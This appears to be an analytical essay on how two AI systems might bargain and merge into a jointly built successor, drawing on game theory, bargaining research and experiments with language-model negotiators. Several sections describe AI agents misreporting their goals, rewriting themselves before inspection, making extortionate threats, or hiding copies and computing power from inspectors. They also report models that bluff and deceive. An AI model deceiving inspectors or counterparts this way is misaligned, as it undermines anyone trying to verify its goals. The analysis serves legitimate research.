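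In the safe example, a successor that follows Critch's rule can try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly, without ever forming the 45% estimate. Each AI, by its own beliefs, values this plan at 2.7, compared with 2 for keeping the money, so the disagreement no longer gives either one a reason to refuse.

But the result of trying the safe now affects how the successor uses everything else it owns. Suppose each AI had given the other's guess a 5% chance. If A's guess opens the lock, A's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 and B's falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the successor uses these new weights for all its later decisions. If B had given A's guess no chance, B's weight would fall to zero and no later observation could raise it.

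### Living with a standing bet

The merger thus contains a bet between the makers on everything the successor will observe, and the maker who predicts worse loses influence. Critch notes that this follows from Pareto optimality. If both makers still wanted a bet that the successor could settle, its policy would not yet be Pareto optimal.

Small disagreements can add up to a very large bet. Suppose A thinks that a kind of event happens 60% of the time, B thinks 50%, and A is right. If they start with equal weights, then after 100 independent observations with 60 events, A's weight would be about 0.88 and B's about 0.12. With the square-root utilities of the previous section, B's share of 100 units would fall from 50 to less than 2. After 500 observations in the same proportion, B's weight would be less than one in 20,000.

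B would probably not still accept this after losing, if it had the choice. It agreed because it expected to win, and it may now think that it was merely unlucky. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines this with a small simulation in which an agent moved around a grid on behalf of two parties. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time.

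In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. By frame 9 it had seen eight successes in a row, which had a probability of only about 0.17 under the second party's model, so it turned towards goal 1. At that point the second party's estimate of its own future reward fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight immediately dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues comment that parties in this position might be tempted to stop cooperating. The result supports the claim that a losing party has a motive to stop cooperating, but the simulated parties had no way to leave, so it doesn't test what a losing party would do.

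Critch and Russell (2017) therefore say in *Servant of Many Masters* that bets of this kind could make contract negotiations more successful, provided the parties stay willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. They leave for future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the system after building it.

A full merger avoids that case, since B has shut down by the time it loses. But the successor must also be unable to reopen the bargain. If Alice and Bob expect it to give the loser half the cake anyway, the arrangement is worth only 20 to each of them instead of 27. Whether the successor has a reason to break the bet depends on how they build it. One with fixed equal weights and an instruction to honour the bet would have a reason to break it, because after seeing a red cake it would score an even split at 20 and the whole cake for Alice at 15. One with Critch's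 weights would score them at 20 and 27, so it would have no reason to break the bet.

The rule also depends on A and B reporting their beliefs honestly, and Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem. One referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought the rule discourages cheating, because a party that submits a model it doesn't believe will tend to predict badly and lose weight. This is only partly right, because in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, A could raise its expected weight from 0.688 to 0.692 by claiming to be certain of the event, although it would lose all its influence if the event didn't happen. Another referee doubted that parties could state their beliefs precisely enough, or that people would insist on Pareto optimality if a fairer arrangement was available.

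### Can the successor have one set of beliefs?

Giving the successor a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, as Dai assumed, would be simpler, but it usually conflicts with respecting what the members agree on. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) shows this for groups in which every member, and the group as a whole, maximises expected utility with its own probabilities. If the group must prefer X to Y whenever all its members do, then under some technical conditions the only solution is a dictatorship, in which the group copies one member. If the group must also prefer X when some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, there is no solution unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

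This result does not apply to Critch's successor. Mongin's framework requires an outcome to have the same value in every state of the world, but the successor values giving Alice the cake more if the cake is red.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) instead question whether a group should always respect unanimity. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses and 0 if there is no duel. Both prefer to fight because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Their average utility from fighting is −2 whoever wins, so a group that averages utilities should call off the duel. The gentlemen agree only because their opposite beliefs cancel out their opposite interests. Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a term they borrow from Mongin. They require the group to respect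 unanimity only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under this weaker condition, both the group's utility function and its probabilities are linear combinations of the members'.

Dai's AIs are in much the same position as the gentlemen. Each values the contents of the safe at the equivalent of $1.50, so if both pay for a try, they spend $2 on a prize worth less. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that a plan passes only if there is some set of beliefs that would give every party a reason to agree if they all shared it. The AIs' plan fails because a try is worthwhile only if the guess has more than a 2/3 chance of being right, and two different combinations can't both have that.

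These are good reasons for an outsider to disapprove of the two tries. They matter less in a merger, which needs the consent of both AIs. An AI that is 90% sure of its guess won't give up 2.7 for 2 just because an economist thinks that one of the two AIs must be wrong.

When new evidence arrives, the result of averaging can also depend on whether the group averages before or after updating. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a version of the duel in which the second gentleman may have a better weapon. Suppose both men then learn that he doesn't. The group gives the first man an 83% chance of being the stronger if it averages their beliefs before updating, and 72% if it averages them afterwards. With Dietrich's utilities, this difference changes whether the group favours or opposes the duel.

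He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a group avoids such inconsistencies only if it combines its members' utilities linearly and their probabilities geometrically. Linear pooling is the ordinary weighted average. Geometric (or logarithmic) pooling multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. But geometric pooling doesn't get the safe open, because if each AI gives its own guess 90% and the other's 5%, and they agree about the rest, the pooled chance of each guess is still only about 45%.

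Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the two kinds of pooling in a different setting. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it predicts and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They ask when every member of a group gains from replacing its own distribution with the pooled one. This can't happen under linear pooling, which works like choosing one member at random as dictator, so members with very different preferences can do each other a lot of harm. Under logarithmic pooling, it is possible only with three or more outcomes.

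For example, suppose two members each give 70% to a shared favourite outcome, 29.9% to a second choice of their own, and 0.1% to the other's second choice. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the shared favourite about 95%, and both members gain. The linear pool leaves it at 70% and gives 15% to each member's least favourite outcome, so both lose. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no positive weights let every member gain.

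This suggests that compromise works best when the members share a favourite and each strongly dislikes the other's alternative. But it is weak evidence about mergers, because the paper models components within one neural network. A member that doesn't pool gets its own distribution, whereas A may face a war with B if they don't merge. The paper also uses one distribution for both predictions and preferences, which removes the distinction between them that causes the trouble in Dai's example, where the AIs value the safe equally and disagree only about the combination.

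### Would capable agents still disagree?

Perhaps highly capable AIs would share their evidence until they agreed, and the successor could then use their common beliefs. One reason to hope for this is a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two agents have the same prior, and each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal.

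The theorem doesn't cover agents with different priors, such as those in Dai's example. Suppose A's prior for some claim is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, so A's odds are 21 times B's. If they share all their evidence and agree how strongly it supports the claim, it multiplies both odds by the same factor, so A's odds remain 21 times B's. Strong evidence still brings their probabilities closer together. Evidence that favours the claim by 100 to 1 raises A's probability to 99.9% and B's to 97.7%. But the AIs may have to decide whether to merge before such evidence exists, as in Dai's example, where they must decide before anyone has tried the lock.

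Critch's theorem applies to whatever disagreement remains after such an exchange, but the exchange itself may be difficult. The standing bet gives A a reason to withhold useful evidence, because B would stop betting against A after seeing it. B should also be suspicious of any bet that A is keen to make. Critch suggests that the parties could trade information for influence, with Alice accepting a lower starting weight in return for Bob's observations, but he leaves the design of such a trade open.

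## How would the weights be settled, and could the bargaining fail?

Critch's rule determines how a successor's weights change after a merger, but A and B still have to choose the weights it starts with. Game theorists have studied choices like this since the 1950s, usually by asking what each party would get if the talks failed.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy 20% of everything they own, leaving the rest to the winner. If both have linear utilities, A expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total from a war and B expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These two numbers are the disagreement point. Peace saves the other 0.2, so any deal that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76 is better for both than fighting.

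The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is what it gets above its disagreement point. In this example the two gains always add up to 0.2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. A and B therefore gain 0.1 each and end up with 0.66 and 0.34.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The deal must be Pareto optimal, and parties in identical positions must get equal results. The deal also shouldn't change if one party measures its utility in different units, or if the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same solution in 1982 from a model of haggling, in which two players take turns making offers and delay leaves both worse off.

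The right weight is the one that makes the successor choose the outcome Nash's solution selects. If A and B had square-root utilities, the solution would give A about 68% of the resources, and a successor with w of about 0.59 would choose that split. With linear utilities, the solution is a 66/34 split, which no weight would make the successor choose, so A and B would have to write the split into its instructions or pick its goal by lottery.

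Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975. They rejected Nash's condition about unchosen options and gave each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the war example this also gives 0.66 and 0.34. But suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, get nothing without a deal, and B can't use more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33, because A's largest possible gain is twice B's.

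The disagreement point is also open to argument. Suppose A and B could keep talking indefinitely, neither could use the resources in the meantime, and either could start the war at any time. In Rubinstein's model, two very patient players would then split everything evenly unless one of them could do better by fighting. A could do better by fighting, so it would get 0.56, just enough to keep it from attacking, and B would get 0.44. A and B could therefore agree on every fact about the war and still disagree about who should get a tenth of everything they own.

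### Bluffing about strength

If A convinces B that A has a 0.8 chance of victory, the disagreement point moves to 0.64 and 0.16, and A's share under Nash's solution rises from 0.66 to 0.74. A successful bluff would therefore gain A 8% of the total. This gives B good reason to doubt A's claim, which is a problem for A if the claim is true.

Honest disagreement would have to be quite large to rule out every deal. If A puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, it wants at least 0.56, so B would have to expect more than 0.44 from a war. For that, B would have to put its own chance of victory above 0.55, while A puts B's chance at 0.3. But private information, the first of Fearon's two main causes of war, can lead to fighting even when a deal exists that both sides would accept.

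Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory to 0.8. B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has it, and must make one final offer. If B offers slightly more than 0.64, A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps about 0.36. If B offers slightly more than 0.56, A accepts if it has no weapon and fights if it does. B then gets about 0.44 with 80% probability and 0.16 with 20% probability, an average of about 0.38. The lower offer is better for B, so one time in five they fight a war that both would have avoided if B had known about the weapon. With these numbers, B should make the lower offer whenever it thinks the weapon is less than about 29% likely.

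A might not want to prove that it has the weapon, since this could show B how to defend against it. A participant in one forum discussion of AI mergers suggested that B could first bind itself to give A a larger share if an inspection confirms A's claim, for example by building the promise into a successor while A watches. Others objected that A gives something away merely by admitting to a secret, and that B would have to reveal its own code for A to trust the promise. The secret might even be a way of cheating on such promises. One objector concluded that the two AIs would need a neutral arbiter with control of their resources before they could start bargaining, which is already most of a merger.

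A better procedure for making offers won't generally solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller both have private information, no voluntary procedure that makes honesty the best strategy for both can guarantee every worthwhile trade. But the theorem assumes that neither side can prove what it knows, so it might not apply to two AIs that could open themselves to inspection.

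In a discussion of Dai's 2019 post on coordination between AIs, one reader thought that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, because otherwise they would agree to avoid the costs. On this view, if AIs were better than humans at establishing such knowledge, their bargaining would fail less often. The reply was that this assumes that an agreement could be enforced. Suppose both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise its chance of taking B to 99%. A could also take B over peacefully and pay compensation for the 10% chance that B had given up, but nothing would stop A from later taking the compensation back.

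The reply is correct, and it describes Fearon's commitment problem. A merger is meant to solve it, since A would no longer exist to attack after losing the roll. The reader's point about knowledge then becomes more important, because private information is the main cause of war that a binding merger leaves in place. Another commenter doubted that greater intelligence would help much, as it may improve deception as quickly as it improves detection.

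Fearon also considers stakes that the parties can't divide. The universe is such a stake in Dai's example, where a paperclip AI and a staple AI each need 60% of it. Choosing the successor by lottery solves this problem if the loser can't keep fighting. For much the same reason, Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem.

### Raising one's weight before the merger

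If expected results in war determine the weights, an agent can gain by strengthening its position before the talks. In the forum discussion about proving hidden strength, a sceptic argued that if a paperclip-making AI's share depends on how hard it is to defeat, the AI has a reason to build defences until it gets the share it wants. A supporter of mergers answered that it wouldn't need to build anything, because the two AIs could take into account the likely course of an arms race and the resources it would consume when bargaining.

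Suppose A can raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8 by spending 3% of the joint resources on weapons. It then gets 74% of what is left, or about 0.72 of the original total instead of 0.66. B then has reason to spend another 3% to bring A's chance back to 0.7, since this raises B's share of the original total from 0.25 to 0.32. A ends up with 0.62 and B with 0.32, both less than if neither had armed. They could avoid this by merging early, but only if both can estimate how the arms race would have gone.

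The weaker party can also gain by making war more destructive. If A's chance of victory is 0.7, B's share under Nash's solution is 0.3 plus 0.2 times the fraction that war would destroy. If B plants explosives in the factories so that a war would destroy half of everything instead of a fifth, its share rises from 0.34 to 0.40. The supporter of mergers accepted this kind of result, saying that a successor would give more priority to paperclips if the paperclip-making AI had a button that could wipe out half of the other side's utility.

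An agent can get a better deal by misreporting its goals, which is easier than planting explosives. Under Nash's solution, A gains nothing by multiplying its utility function by ten, because the units don't matter, but it can gain by misreporting the function's shape. Suppose A and B both have square-root utilities, are dividing 100 units, and get nothing without a deal. If both are honest, each gets 50. If A claims to have linear utility, the solution maximises x√(100 − x), where x is A's share, and A gets about 67, raising its real utility from 7.07 to 8.16.

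Secure joint construction could expose a false report about A's current code, but A can make the report true by rewriting itself before the inspection, like the agent in Ngo's example that makes itself get angry if it has no cake. The successor will then pursue the goal A adopted rather than A's original one. A successor that treats A's utility as linear would exchange A's 67 units for a coin toss between 140 units and nothing, which is worth only 5.9 under A's original utility function. Ngo thought that an agent could still gain more from lying than it loses by changing its goal, and for a small change it probably would.

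Dai's remedy was to bargain over each AI's original goals, worked out from its training history, but Ngo doubted this would work against an equally intelligent deceiver. He thought even records of the opponent's behavior when it was less intelligent might not help, since a sincere change of goals looks much like getting better at hiding bad ones. He added that AIs able to read each other's goals wouldn't need joint construction, and that his objection stood if they couldn't. The first claim is too strong, because A could know B's goals perfectly and still need something to stop B from keeping its factories.

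Another reply was that AIs might develop a way to verifiably reveal their internals on condition that the other side did the same. AIs that could do this would reach better deals with each other, so they would have a reason to learn how. The commenter compared it to a Cold War story from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left some of each other's spies alone so that, if a flock of geese set off the warning radars, the spies could report that no attack was under way. Mutual disclosure would prevent a lot of bluffing about weapons. It would be less effective if an AI changed its goals before revealing its internals, and it requires a way to read goals from inside a neural network.

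### Extortion and races to commit

Worsening the other side's prospects can become extortion. Suppose that without a deal A and B would live apart in peace, with 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and that a merger would add 0.2 to their total. Equal gains give them 0.6 and 0.4. B then threatens to spend 0.05 to destroy 0.25 of A's resources if A refuses its terms. If both treat this threat as the new disagreement point, each would have 0.25 without a deal, and Nash's solution gives them 0.5 each, so B gains 0.1 from a threat that would hurt both if carried out.

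An obvious remedy is to count only what each party would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. B would then have no reason to destroy A's property, so its threat to do so wouldn't count. But B might claim to value destroying A's factories for its own sake, or change itself so that it does. One forum participant thought enforcement would be fairly easy for AIs but bargaining would be hard, and that the hardest part would be distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

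A can also try to settle the matter by committing itself first. In the war example, suppose A alters itself so that it will fight unless it gets at least 0.75. B should give in, because 0.25 is slightly better than the 0.24 it expects from war. But B can also commit to fight unless it gets at least 0.43, which leaves A 0.57, also slightly better than war. If both do this before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.18 and they fight.

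Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Each side wants to commit early, so it may commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about its opponent. Secure joint construction can't prevent this, since the race happens before anyone starts building. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) covers bargaining failures between AI systems, including how such systems could make credible commitments without ending up in destructive conflict.

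### Deals that leave the winner open

Binding commitments don't guarantee a deal if the parties disagree about what would happen without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. A player who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. Suppose each player expects that, without a deal, they would dare and the other would swerve. Each then expects 5, so neither will accept a fair coin toss over who gets to dare, because its expected payoff is only 3.

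A safe Pareto improvement avoids the dispute. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 for agreements that leave everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally choose this, because swerving always pays it more. But the two can agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit to act on the results as follows:

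| What the players write | Original result | Result under the agreement | How they produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | A lottery between both daring and both swerving |

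Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They don't have to agree on who would have won. A player who is sure of winning still expects 5, and now loses less if it is wrong.

This depends on the players treating the two games alike, on binding commitments and, in this version, on payments between them. A and B could use such an agreement to make a failed negotiation less destructive, but the more aggressive player would still get the larger weight.

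*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds the improvement into the agents themselves. Players submit programs that choose their actions. If the programs' usual choices would lead to an inefficient result, the programs switch to one that is better for both players, which the paper calls renegotiation. If A demands 0.75 and B demands 0.43, for example, they might settle on 0.66 and 0.34 instead of fighting. However, a party that expects renegotiation to prevent a fight may demand more in the first place. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game avoids this by scaling all the payoffs together.

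Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. Bob gives his AI agent an extra goal that he doesn't share, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business can then threaten to burn $100 instead. The threat is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if the other person carries it out.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and sampled each model's response to a threat 20 times. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked best, closely followed by a method in which the model detects a money-burning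 threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The translation method had smaller side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

The models are old, and the experiment included no threatener who could choose between the two threats. The experiment is decent evidence that an agent can have a surrogate goal, but it doesn't show whether opponents would believe the agent has that goal and direct their threats at it.

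### Language models as bargainers

The experiments closest to a negotiation between A and B involve language models haggling over prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models buy and sell ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal was always possible. Both sides sent a message and a price in each round, for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The researchers ran 320 trials for each of five models, with each model playing both sides, and varied which side knew the other's limit.

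The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. When both sides knew both limits, they split the gains fairly evenly, close to Nash's solution. The surprise came when only one side knew the other's limit, which should have been an advantage:

| Model | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
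| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

The informed side did worse in every case, even though it tried to mislead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this is because the uninformed side opened with ambitious demands and the informed side made concessions towards them. GPT-5.2 judged honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (full helpfulness). When only one side was informed, its average score ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across models.

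The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training only the buyer shifted the price in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the available gains and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller shifted the price in the seller's favour by 35–47% and lowered honesty by up to 0.72. In one case the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the buyer traded at a loss. When the model trained against itself, the two sides made fewer deals and the total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

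Present models bluff without being asked to, and training them for profit makes them less honest as well as better at getting good deals. The better deals seem to come from tougher offers rather than more convincing bluffs. After training against itself, the model sent much the same bland messages as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. The high deal rates are weaker evidence about mergers, because the goods cost a few dollars, each negotiation was a one-off, and a failed deal cost each side only a small profit. If failure meant war, even a 2% failure rate would be alarming.

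Current language models may also be unusually agreeable. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while humans made concessions to be fair. Bayesian agents, which calculate probabilities and aim for the largest gain, bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. A and B maximise expected utility, so they would probably bargain more like the Bayesian agents.

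Language models have been much less agreeable in simulated military crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which eight model-run countries chose from 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. Every model tested was prone to arms races. Kenneth Payne's 2026 study put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through more than 300 turns of simulated nuclear crises. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models strategically deceived their opponents, and all readily crossed the nuclear threshold. Models playing a war game have nothing of their own to lose, so these results may overstate how willing A and B would be to fight. But they still make it harder to assume that a system that settles amicably over a bag of rice would also settle amicably when the alternative is war.

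## How could the successor be built and given control without either side cheating?

Suppose A and B have agreed on a goal for their successor. Each still has its own factories and a reason to keep some of them, so either could break the deal as easily as a treaty. The deal becomes binding through the way they build the successor and hand control to it.

Secure joint construction grew out of a narrower problem. An AI can easily send its source code to another AI, but it can't easily show that it runs that code. Tim Freeman's solution was for one AI, A, to let itself be replaced by a machine that the other, B, can trust to run known code. A and B both monitor the construction of the new machine, which runs code B has read. A then gives the machine everything it controls and shuts down, so B knows what code now controls A's resources. B would have to go through the same procedure to prove its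 own code.

In Dai's two-sided version, B gives its assets to the same machine. The steps are:

1. **Design.** A proposes a decision procedure for the successor, B makes a counter-proposal, and they continue until both accept the same code.
2. **Construction.** They build the machine where both can watch.
3. **Confirmation.** Each checks that the machine will run the agreed code.
4. **Transfer.** Each gives the successor control of its factories, computers and weapons.
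5. **Shutdown.** A and B stop running.

When a reader objected that this might take a lot of resources, or be impossible for AIs separated by great distances, Dai agreed and said he was assuming the necessary technology. The steps therefore describe what a merger needs and don't show that anyone could carry them out.

### Who transfers first?

Suppose A and B each have 50 units of resources and linear utilities. Pooling their resources would raise the total from 100 to 120, and the successor would divide whatever it has equally between their goals. If A transfers its 50 units and B doesn't, the successor spends 25 on each goal and B spends its 50 on its own goal. B's goal then gets 75 units, more than the 60 it would get if B also transferred.

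Dai proposed a conditional design to remove this temptation. If only one agent transfers, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer.

| What happens | Successor always divides equally (A/B) | Conditional successor (A/B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both transfer | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Only A transfers | 25/75 | 50/50 |
| Only B transfers | 75/25 | 50/50 |
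| Neither transfers | 50/50 | 50/50 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Under the conditional design, transferring never leaves an agent worse off. If A transfers alone, it has in effect just moved to a new machine. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts work in a similar way, with each party committing to honour the contract on condition that the other does.

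The two transfers don't have to be simultaneous either. If A goes first under Dai's design, B then has a choice between 60 and 50, so it transfers too, and A can work this out in advance. This addresses the concern of one participant in the discussion, who thought that neither AI could safely commit without a single, indivisible exchange of authority and doubted that such an exchange was possible.

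The table assumes that a transfer is instant and leaves A's side as strong as before. In the previous section's war example, A would win with probability 0.7, a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the merger would give A 0.66 and B 0.34. Suppose A's factories can't be used for defence while the successor takes control of them, and A's chance of winning falls to 0.5. B can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from an attack, more than the 0.34 it would get from the merger. The successor would fight just as A would have, but A would also have been weak without the factories.

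B has a reason to attack once its chance of winning exceeds 0.34/0.8, or 42.5%, and A does once its chance exceeds 0.66/0.8, or 82.5%. So the handover is safe only if A's chance stays between 57.5% and 82.5% throughout. A and B could try to stay within these limits by taking turns transferring small amounts. If war would destroy only 5% of their resources, A's chance could safely move less than 3 percentage points in either direction, so they would need much smaller steps.

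*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses a similar process, in which players take turns giving up some of their options before a game. Each must verify the other's last step before taking its own, and the schedule must never give either a reason to stop. Such a schedule doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. But Deng and Conitzer showed that players can always reach cooperation this way if they can also rule out particular ways of randomising their choices. Conitzer and Oesterheld think such commitments are more natural for AI systems, which could commit to the necessary lines of code one at a time. Small steps are less useful for assets that A and B can't divide, such as a single decisive weapon.

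Dai's rule must also define what counts as failing to transfer. Suppose B transfers 40 units and then stops, perhaps because of an accident. If the successor treats this as a failure and acts as A would, it might keep B's 40 units and spend all 90 on A's goal. This risk would deter B from starting. The successor should instead return what B has transferred, so B can't shut down until the whole process is complete.

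To act as A would have, the successor also needs A's goals, knowledge and war plans. B will probably learn these when it inspects the successor, which would leave A worse off than before if the merger fails. A and B could avoid this by having the successor return A's assets to A instead of acting in A's place, as long as A is still running.

### Program equilibrium

Dai conjectured in 2009 that merging is exactly as powerful as knowing each other's source code, in the sense that both make the same cooperation possible. Game theorists had already studied agents that read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit computer programs to choose their actions, with each program able to read the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the following program:

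*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both then cooperate, even though they play only once. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is 50 instead of 60 with the numbers in the middle column above. Neither player gains by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any finite game. Each player has a threat point, the most it can get when all the others try to minimize its payoff. If a combination of strategies gives every player at least its threat point, the players can all submit the same program, which carries out those strategies and punishes anyone whose program is different.

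Dai thought the two approaches were equivalent because AIs that knew each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure and so amount to one agent spread over several machines. When a reader asked for a precise model, Dai described a construction service that builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Players choose whether to transfer their resources to their machine, which then makes their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can submit a program that cooperates if all the players have made the transfer and defects otherwise. This is essentially Tennenholtz's program with the conditional handover added.

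Readers who worked through the mathematics found a gap in the equivalence. Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs will both fail unless they work on the same product. They want an even chance of each product, but if each tosses its own coin, they will choose different products half the time. They need correlated play, in which both follow the same random result.

Agents that can read each other's code can arrange a shared coin toss by each submitting the same program and a randomly chosen 0 or 1. The program adds the two numbers and makes paperclips if the total is even and staples if it is odd. As long as one AI chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. In the readers' first model of a merger, the players couldn't arrange such a toss because they could only name a strategy for each player.

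The solution was to let the players name a joint lottery as well. Both approaches then support the same deals. Dai accepted this and saw no reason why a joint machine couldn't run a lottery. He also noticed that the method with two numbers fails if one AI reveals its number first, because the other can then pick whichever total it prefers. The AIs would need cryptography to keep both numbers secret until neither could change its number. Tennenholtz had left random mixtures of programs for later work, and *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with a general theorem that covers correlated play.

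If programs cooperate only when their code matches exactly, two programs that always behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". A more robust program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates without simulating the other program with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates it and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and every program in the chain copies it. Suppose each agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. An agent that always defects against this program gets an average of 1.03, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

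A merger avoids this fragility because A and B only have to agree on one program. But both approaches assume that the code an agent shows is the code that controls its factories, and the equivalence result doesn't make this easier to check. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, whose programs can reveal what they know if the others do too. That could give B a reason to declare its assets, but A would still need a way to check the declaration.

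### What the inspectors could miss

One participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a forum discussion, suggested that an AI could keep logs for another to audit. The logs would have to match both the agreed code and the AI's visible behaviour. The discussion also notes that the logs could prove that the agreed code is running, but not that nothing else is running. B could attend the construction, transfer its declared assets and shut down in front of A while a copy of B kept running elsewhere. B could also build a second successor in secret.

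The same participant suggested using up B's spare computing power. If B has 1,000 chips and the agreed program needs 600, A can keep the other 400 busy by demanding solutions to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This fails if B has chips that A doesn't know about, or a better way of solving the puzzles. If B solves them 20% faster than A thinks, it needs only about 333 chips for them and has 67 left for something else. B might also refuse, because keeping all its chips busy would leave it vulnerable to attack.

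The conditional design doesn't detect a hidden copy, because the successor would see two completed transfers and carry out the joint plan. A copy with no assets might not matter much. One participant thought the original AIs wouldn't need to shut down, since the successor would outcompete them. This is reasonable if the original AIs have given up everything, but a copy that has kept some factories and knows exactly how the successor works would be more dangerous.

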